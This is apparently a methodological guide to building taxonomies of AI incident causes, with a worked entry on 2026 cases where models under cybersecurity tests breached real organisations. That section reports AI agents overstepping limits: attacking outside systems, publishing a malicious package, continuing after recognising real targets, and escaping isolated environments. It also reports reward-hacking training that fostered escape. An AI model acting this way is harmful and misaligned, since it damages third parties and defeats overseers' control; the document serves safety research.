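The best way to decide whether two incidents belong in the same category is to check whether the same repair would fix both. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to decide when developers have tested an agent enough. One of its definitions counts a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not address it.

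To apply this to a taxonomy, take two flaws and ask whether repairing each one would also prevent the failures caused by the other.

| Answer | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both repairs would prevent both kinds of failure | Merge them | An altered X-ray and a pair of printed glasses each fool an image model |
| Only one repair would prevent both | Put the narrower flaw under the broader one | A prompt accepts any text where it needs a number; a prompt mixes outside text with instructions |
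| Neither repair would help with the other | Keep them separate | A search engine ignores the word "not"; police submit unsuitable photos |

In the second row, accepting only digits would fix just the first prompt, while a reliable way to separate instructions from outside text would fix both, if one existed.

The test works only if the repair is specific. "Test the product more thoroughly" might prevent every failure in the table, so it would put them all in one category. In their labelling instructions for coding agents, Li, Hays and colleagues avoid this by asking for the concrete defect instead of the failure to detect it. A repair is specific enough if an engineer could carry it out and someone else could check the result.

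Large categories are especially worth checking for more than one flaw. One way to check is to pick ten incidents from the category at random and write down a repair for each without looking at the category's definition. If six need better training data and four need a different setting, the category contains at least two flaws. Gao and colleagues' category of 440 reliability incidents almost certainly contains more than one.

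A flaw that needs its own repair should have its own category, even if only one incident supports it. But researchers should not split a category when the evidence is too thin to tell the new categories apart. If coders can learn from most reports only that a car failed to detect a cyclist, they cannot tell a training flaw from a faulty camera, and would mostly be guessing which category to use. Researchers should keep those cases in the broader category and move them when an investigation identifies the cause.

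### A worked entry from the 2026 agent tests

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google came from misconfigured test environments, so they can share one entry. Anthropic described its cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises run with Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. In these exercises, a model tries to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had entered outside systems, which belonged to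 three organisations in all.

One of Meta's models exploited a flaw in another company's service, and in August Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google's cases became public in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May during tests by Irregular, The Business Times reported in *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

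The general cause gives the following entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Unintended network access in an agent's test environment |
| Description | An agent under test can reach outside systems that the people running the test meant to keep out of reach |
| Lifecycle stage | Evaluation before release |
| Evidence | Known; seven reported breaches by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all in tests by one evaluator |
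| Detection | Try to connect to outside systems from inside the environment before each evaluation; monitor network activity during it |
| Mitigation | Block every connection except the one to the model; tell the agent which targets it may attack; stop any run that goes beyond them |
| Parent | CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges (provisional) |
| Include | Tests in which someone left a connection open by mistake |
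| Exclude | Tests with deliberate internet access; agents that break out of a sealed environment |

The name refers to the open connection, not to the failure to check for it. Most of the detection and mitigation advice comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also recommends confirming that each exercise is solvable. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after having trouble reaching the fictional target.

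CWE-250, which MITRE also calls "Excessive Agency", is only a rough fit. The test environments had more network access than the exercises needed, which is a similar mistake, but CWE may contain a closer parent.

The exclusions matter because two well-known cases look similar. OpenAI's models also broke into a real organisation, Hugging Face, during a test in July. According to Anthropic, those models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Closing a connection that someone had left open would not have stopped them, so the case needs a different entry. The Business Times lists OpenAI among the companies affected by Irregular's tests but does not identify the breach, so the researcher should leave OpenAI out of this count until a source describes that case separately.

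The other exclusion is an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, but the institute had given it internet access on purpose.

Although the harm reached outside organisations, the systems were still under test, so the entry belongs in the separate table for pre-deployment cases.

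### A configuration flaw or a machine-learning flaw

The open connection is an ordinary configuration weakness. If Irregular had been testing a conventional program that scans networks for flaws, and someone had left it connected to the internet by mistake, it too might have probed real systems, and the fix would have been the same.

But a capable agent makes the mistake much more dangerous. A conventional scanner usually works through the addresses and techniques in its instructions. When one of Anthropic's models could not reach its target, it scanned about 9,000 others. To publish a malicious software package, another model found an email provider that would let it sign up, opened an account with the package registry and uploaded the package, which then ran on 15 real systems. The severity of this configuration weakness therefore depends on what the agent can do, so a team that considered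 an environment safe for last year's model should check it again for this year's.

Two other conditions may be machine-learning weaknesses. One is the prompt, which told the models that they had no internet access but did not limit where they could look. Anthropic now recommends using an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim about the environment can be false. A conventional program would ignore both sentences, but a language model may treat the false claim as evidence that everything it finds is part of the exercise. Researchers could test this by giving the same model each prompt in a simulated internet and counting how often it attacks a target outside the exercise.

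The other condition concerns how developers train models. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, meaning the software and procedures around the model were more at fault than the model's own behaviour. By the end of August it had also named two alignment problems. The models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

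Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed to the incidents. It deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment is good evidence that such tasks can produce this behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the incidents.

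| Condition | Classification | Status of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment has an open connection | Ordinary configuration weakness | Known |
| The prompt makes a false claim instead of setting a limit | Candidate machine-learning weakness | Potential |
| Training tasks reward cheating | Candidate machine-learning weakness | Potential |

According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google did not regard its cases as misalignment, because Gemini stopped once it identified the services it had broken into as real. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the damage, which better judgement in the model would only have limited. The model's judgement matters more in tests like the UK institute's, which need internet access.

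Developers have a reason to prefer an explanation that blames a contractor's settings. The contractor agrees with them about the open connection, so that part is well supported. It is less certain that the open connection is the whole explanation. Anthropic has not finished its analysis and plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Seven breaches and one evaluator

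The seven breaches by models from three developers are limited evidence that this weakness is widespread, because they share a cause. One evaluator, Irregular, left its test environments open, and several developers relied on it without noticing. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). In September it confirmed that Google's breaches were part of the same issue.

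Statisticians often adjust for this kind of dependence with a formula for the effective number of independent records:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

Here *n* is the number of records and *r* measures how strongly they depend on one another, from 0 for independent records to 1 for copies. With seven breaches, the effective number is 7 if *r* is 0, about 1.8 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if *r* is 1.

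The right value of *r* depends on the question. It is close to 1 when estimating how many evaluators make this mistake, because every breach involves the same evaluator. It is lower when studying what models do when they find an open connection, because the models came from different developers and behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four runs after recognising that the target was real, while Gemini and Anthropic's newest model stopped.

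The records may overlap even for that question. Anthropic and Google each describe an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real one. If Irregular gave both developers the same exercise, their models may have attacked the same company, in which case the seven breaches involved only six victims.

The databases can add further duplicates. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries dated 6 August for Meta's breach, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026). A third, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), combines Meta's case with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. A fourth, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers Anthropic's cases again. A researcher who counted each entry as a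 separate incident would count Meta's breach three times. The first two entries are also easy to mistake for different incidents, because one describes changes to another company's internal systems and the other reports no damage.

Each entry in the taxonomy should give the number of separate organisations that made the mistake as well as the number of incidents. Four incidents at four unrelated organisations are better evidence of a recurring weakness than seven traced to a single organisation. An entry based on only one organisation can stay as provisional, since the fix may still help others.

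This entry may already apply to a second organisation. Anthropic searched the records of its internal tests and found various misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. If any of those environments had an unintended network connection, that one harmless case would be better evidence of how widespread the weakness is than Google's three breaches.

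## Testing and revising the taxonomy

A taxonomy usually fits the incidents its builder used to write it, so it needs testing on incidents the builder has not read. The tests below check whether other people can apply the rules, whether the categories cover later incidents, and whether each category leads to a repair. It makes sense to test the rules first, because a coverage figure means little if coders can't agree on where an incident belongs.

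### Giving the rules to new coders

At least two coders who did not help write the rules should separately classify the same unseen incidents. Cohen's kappa measures their overall agreement, but the builder also needs to know which categories they confuse. The builder can find this out by counting, for each pair of categories, how often one coder chose the first and the other chose the second.

Schwengber Kelm and colleagues made a similar count for software. They trained three language models to predict a vulnerability's CWE type from its description, then compared the predictions with the official labels. The table shows the most common errors among the 25 most frequent types.

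| Official label | Model's answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CWE-77) | Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 28–30% |
| Improper privilege management (CWE-269) | Improper access control (CWE-284) | 16–17% |
| Improper authentication (CWE-287) | Improper access control (CWE-284) | 9–10% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | Command injection (CWE-77) | 8–9% |
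| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 8–9% |

All three models made nearly the same errors. Schwengber Kelm and colleagues therefore blame the way CWE divides up weaknesses, and expect better labelling guidelines to help more than a better model. The models learned from labels that people had assigned, so they may also have copied people's inconsistencies, which clearer guidelines would help reduce too.

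Some labeling errors matter less than others because the weaknesses confused are closely related. Operating system command injection, for example, is a narrower form of command injection, so a report labeled as one instead of the other would probably still reach the right team. When the researchers accepted any answer from the correct family of weaknesses, the models' average score rose from about 81% to 90%. With 83 types, it rose only from 68% to 70%, mainly because most of those types had no related types on the list.

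The builder should reread the incidents behind each pair of categories that coders confuse. Suppose two coders disagree about 12 false matches by face recognition systems. One chooses "too little training data from a group the product serves", and the other chooses "default match threshold too low for a promoted use". If the reports mention neither the threshold nor the training data, the cases belong in a broader category. If they do, the coding rules need a sentence explaining how to choose between the two labels, or when to use both.

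The choice of coders matters too. CWE's mapping guidance recommends checking a label with a colleague who has slightly different skills and experience. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes a list that researchers refined with topic experts and tested on crowdsourced annotators. Members of the public can judge well whether a description of harm is clear, but testing a taxonomy of technical weaknesses also requires engineers.

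A small sample can miss a pair of categories that coders confuse. The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose its ten pilot incidents to include at least one from each of its seven risk domains. This ensures that rare domains appear, but a single incident has a one-in-three chance of exposing a confusion that affects a third of cases. With ten incidents per category, the chance is 98%. The coders need new incidents after each change to the rules.

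### Classifying later incidents

We can test whether the list will last by building it on older incidents, then classifying newer ones without changing it. The split between older and newer uses the date of the event, as in the original count, because some incidents reach AIID late.

The main result is the share of causes that fit no category. Suppose there are 200 later incidents. In 60, the system worked as intended, and in another 50, the reports don't give a cause. Each of the remaining 90 has one known or probable cause, and nine of those causes fit no category. The share is nine out of 90, or 10%. Dividing by all 200 would give 4.5% and make the taxonomy look more complete than it is. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%.

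If few incidents fall outside the taxonomy, its categories may be too broad. Almost any incident would fit a category called "the system made an error", so the builder should read some of the incidents that supposedly fit as well as the ones that don't.

### Estimating coverage with Good–Turing

New incidents take time to arrive. The Good–Turing estimate uses only the labels the builder already has:

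*coverage = 1 − (categories seen once / all labels)*

With 12 such categories among 200 labels, estimated coverage is 1 − 12/200, or 94%. If the source stays the same, about 94% of new labels should fall into categories the builder has already seen, and the rest should need new ones.

This works by treating each label in turn as if it had arrived last. For 188 of the 200 labels, the same category appears among the other 199. The remaining 12 would each have required a new category. Their share, 12 in 200, is a reasonable guess at the chance that the next label will require one too.

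*STADS* (2018) recounts that Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The paper applies it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program many generated inputs to find faults, and uses it to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to bug reports from beta testers. They argue that it tends to overestimate the undiscovered share, because a bug that only one person has reported counts as evidence of undiscovered bugs even if none remain. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, 50 reports gave an average estimate of 8.1% for the undiscovered share, slightly above the true average of 7.7%. But the estimate is an upper bound only on average, and it was too low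 in 43% of the simulations with 50 reports, so a builder shouldn't treat 94% coverage as a guaranteed minimum.

The formula also assumes that each observation comes independently from the same distribution, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states, but AI incidents often arrive in clusters. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when neighbouring observations depend strongly on each other, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how much data there is.

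If a database held two copies of every incident, the 200 labels would become 400 and no category would appear only once. Estimated coverage would rise to 100%, although nobody had learned anything new. Repeated failures also inflate the estimate, but by less. Suppose the 200 labels include ten groups of eight incidents, and each group has its own category, system and mechanism. Counting each group once leaves 130 labels and 22 categories seen once, so estimated coverage falls from 94% to 83%.

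The mix of incidents also changes over time. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, incidents involving systems that generate video, voices or images have risen sharply since 2022 and now make up around half of those reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that models can show unexpected capabilities after release, which can lead to incidents of a kind nobody anticipated. For example, a list of categories from 2021 could have had excellent estimated coverage but still lacked a category for chatbots that invent court cases.

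Comparing the estimate with the later incidents can reveal such a change. In the example, Good–Turing predicted that 6% of new causes wouldn't fit, and 10% didn't. The confidence interval for the 10% figure includes 6%, so the difference could be chance. If 20 of the 90 had not fitted, the figure would have been 22%, with an interval of about 15% to 32%, which excludes 6%. That would probably mean that the source had changed or that the older incidents were less independent than the formula assumes.

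However, a list can have high coverage without being useful. The rarest of Gao and colleagues' eight categories has four incidents, so the estimated coverage of their list is 100%. GCVE's list of about 730 software weaknesses has a slightly lower estimated coverage, 99.9%, but it is the only one of the two detailed enough for a developer to learn from it what to repair.

### Checking that a category leads to a repair

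An engineer who did not help build the taxonomy should be able to name a specific repair for each category. Incident reports can suggest repairs, since they often describe what companies did afterwards.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected these responses from 9,705 news articles in the OECD's monitor, AIID and the AIAAIC repository. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, extracted the actions that each article mentioned. It found actions in 6,893 articles (71%), although the paper's method section gives 6,902. The model then drafted categories from the actions in batches of 2,000 incidents.

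The researchers compared these drafts by hand with MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy, which sorts 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories and 23 subcategories. Many real responses did not fit this taxonomy, so the researchers added four categories: restricting or withdrawing a system, legal enforcement, financial and market measures, and denial of responsibility. They also added nine subcategories, two of them within MIT's existing categories.

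GPT-5-mini then labelled the responses, using up to five subcategories for each text. Of its 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) were in the new subcategories. This is a large gap in the original list, which was based on published advice, and a good reason to test such lists against incidents. Popchanovska and colleagues describe a 67% increase in coverage, but this is the ratio of the 9,629 new labels to the 14,365 others. The number of subcategories grew by 39%, from 23 to 32.

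The validation was fairly weak. The researchers reviewed 300 randomly chosen texts and revised the prompt until they were satisfied. They counted a label as accurate if they agreed that it applied, but they published no accuracy score or agreement statistic. Changing the prompt altered the categories' shares by only 1 to 3%, which suggests that the model was consistent but doesn't show that its labels were correct. The study also counts articles instead of incidents.

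A bigger problem for a weakness taxonomy is that a response may not fix anything. The table uses two cases from the study: Air Canada's chatbot and disturbing videos in YouTube's app for children.

| Response | Effect on the underlying flaw |
|---|---|
| YouTube apologises | None |
| YouTube removes more than 50 channels | Removes known videos, but similar ones may still get through |
| YouTube uses machine learning to find the most harmful videos | May be a repair, if tests show that fewer harmful videos get through |
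| Air Canada suspends its chatbot | Prevents more mistakes by this chatbot, but does not explain how to build a better one |

The builder can use such reports to find possible repairs, but needs to test the system before and after a repair to know whether the repair works. If nobody can name a specific repair for a category, the category is probably too broad or describes a harm instead of a weakness.

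### Revising the list without losing old records

These tests will lead to changes, which can make old and new counts impossible to compare. The safest approach is to give each category a permanent identifier and never reuse it. CWE keeps the page of a retired entry online, marks it as deprecated and gives the reason, such as that the entry made part of the hierarchy unnecessarily complex. Anyone who finds a retired entry's number in an old record can still look up what it meant.

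CWE also gives every entry one of four labels for root-cause mapping:

- **Allowed.** Analysts can use the entry for real vulnerabilities.
- **Allowed with review.** Analysts should read the entry's notes carefully first.
- **Discouraged.** Analysts should not use it, often because it is too abstract.
- **Prohibited.** Analysts must not use it. This covers groupings and retired entries.

The labels let MITRE keep a broad entry in the hierarchy while steering analysts towards narrower ones. MITRE reports that discouraged entries received 5% of the Top 25's mappings in 2025, down from 10% in 2024. It changed its counting method between the two lists, but found a reduction under the old method too. However, the share for fully allowed entries also fell, from 82% to 79%. A machine-learning taxonomy could label "unsafe model setting" as discouraged and "reliability" as prohibited.

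When categories change, a crosswalk shows which old ones correspond to which new ones. CSET's harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database (AIID) shows why some categories correspond only partly. The table compares fields from the first edition, in AIID's *CSETv0*, with those in AIID's field list for the second.

| First edition | Second edition | Crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium or low autonomy | Autonomy level 1, 2 or 3 | Close match, in that order |
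| Whether anyone died | Number of deaths | Works only from the second edition to the first |
| Whether the outcome was accidental, or deliberate or expected | Whether someone developed or deployed the AI to do the harm | Partial, so coders need to reread the incidents |
| Cause within the AI system | No such field | None |

The missing cause field matters most for a weakness taxonomy. The first edition covered about 100 incidents and recorded whether the system didn't do what its designers intended (45 incidents), failed because of its surroundings or inputs (35), or could not be adequately monitored or controlled (16). Researchers can't extend those counts with the second edition's labels, which omit causes. CSET stopped annotating incidents in June 2024, after covering nearly 300, so anyone who wants the causes of later incidents will have to code them.

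Changing which incidents count can reverse a ranking. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give separate totals for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Arts and entertainment has more incidents than transport in the full set (35 to 28), but fewer among those that meet the definition (19 to 21). Publishing both totals lets readers see how the definition affects the ranking.

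Every label should include the version of the taxonomy used to assign it. CSET's first edition is described on its own page as the second. The AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies shows 23 specific domains for MIT's risk taxonomy, while the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 24 subdomains. Without a version number, a researcher could mistake a category that did not yet exist for one with no incidents.

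Adding a category creates the same difficulty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation and abuse to CSET's ten types of harm. If an older record has no label for psychological harm, there may have been none, or nobody may have checked for it. The record should distinguish "no" from "not checked".

Recoding every old incident gives the cleanest comparison. When MIT's tracker changed its classification tool in June 2025, its author, Mylius, reclassified the whole dataset (*Incident Tracker*, 2025). The same update replaced a severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5 and revised the definitions, so rescaling the old scores would not have been enough. Language models make recoding much cheaper, which Mylius gives as one reason for using them. The old labels should stay beside the new ones so others can see what changed.

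If people do the coding and can't reread every incident, they can reread a random sample to estimate how many belong in each new category. Suppose the builder splits a category of 300 incidents in two. Coders reread a random 60 and put 45 in the first new category. About 75% of the old category probably belongs there, with a 95% interval of roughly 63% to 84%. This estimate is enough to adjust a trend, but not to label the other 240 incidents individually.

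The builder should publish a list of changes with each version. MITRE did this for CWE 5.0, which retired three weaknesses. It also released a parallel version, 4.21, for people whose software still reads the old format.

### Keeping rare but severe weaknesses

Long lists are hard to use, so a builder may want to remove categories with few incidents. Moving the 12 categories seen once into a single "other" category would raise the Good–Turing estimate of coverage from 94% to 100%, but it would discard the information about those flaws.

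In Schwengber Kelm and colleagues' software data, 664 CWE types appear at least once, but only 83 have 100 records or more. The researchers used a cut-off of 100 records so that their models would have enough examples of each type, which is reasonable for training. Using the same frequency cut-off to revise CWE would delete nearly nine in ten of the types that occur.

Rare weaknesses can also cost more than common ones. Suppose a badly chosen threshold causes 100 incidents a year at $10,000 each, while a flaw in a power-grid controller causes one every 20 years at $100 million. The grid flaw costs $5 million a year on average, five times as much as the threshold. But if its incidents occur independently, there is a 78% chance that five years of records will contain none.

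A builder can avoid this by keeping two lists. The full list includes every weakness that needs its own repair, however rare. A shorter list for everyday coding can fold rare, mild weaknesses into broader categories, but a severe weakness should stay on it if it meets three conditions:

1. At least one well-documented incident, near miss or reproducible test supports it.
2. It could plausibly kill or gravely injure someone, or cause serious disruption across a region or country.
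3. No other category's repair would prevent it.

The second condition is based on the definition of "severe" harm in CSET's first edition, which includes near misses. Only six of the roughly 100 incidents in that edition were rated severe, so the exception should not make the short list much longer. Builders should judge severity by what could plausibly happen, because the average harm from one or two past incidents is a poor guide.

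A severe category should stay on the short list unless it duplicates another or its supporting evidence turns out to be wrong. Anyone who proposes removing it as a duplicate should name the other category and explain how that category's repair would have prevented the harm.
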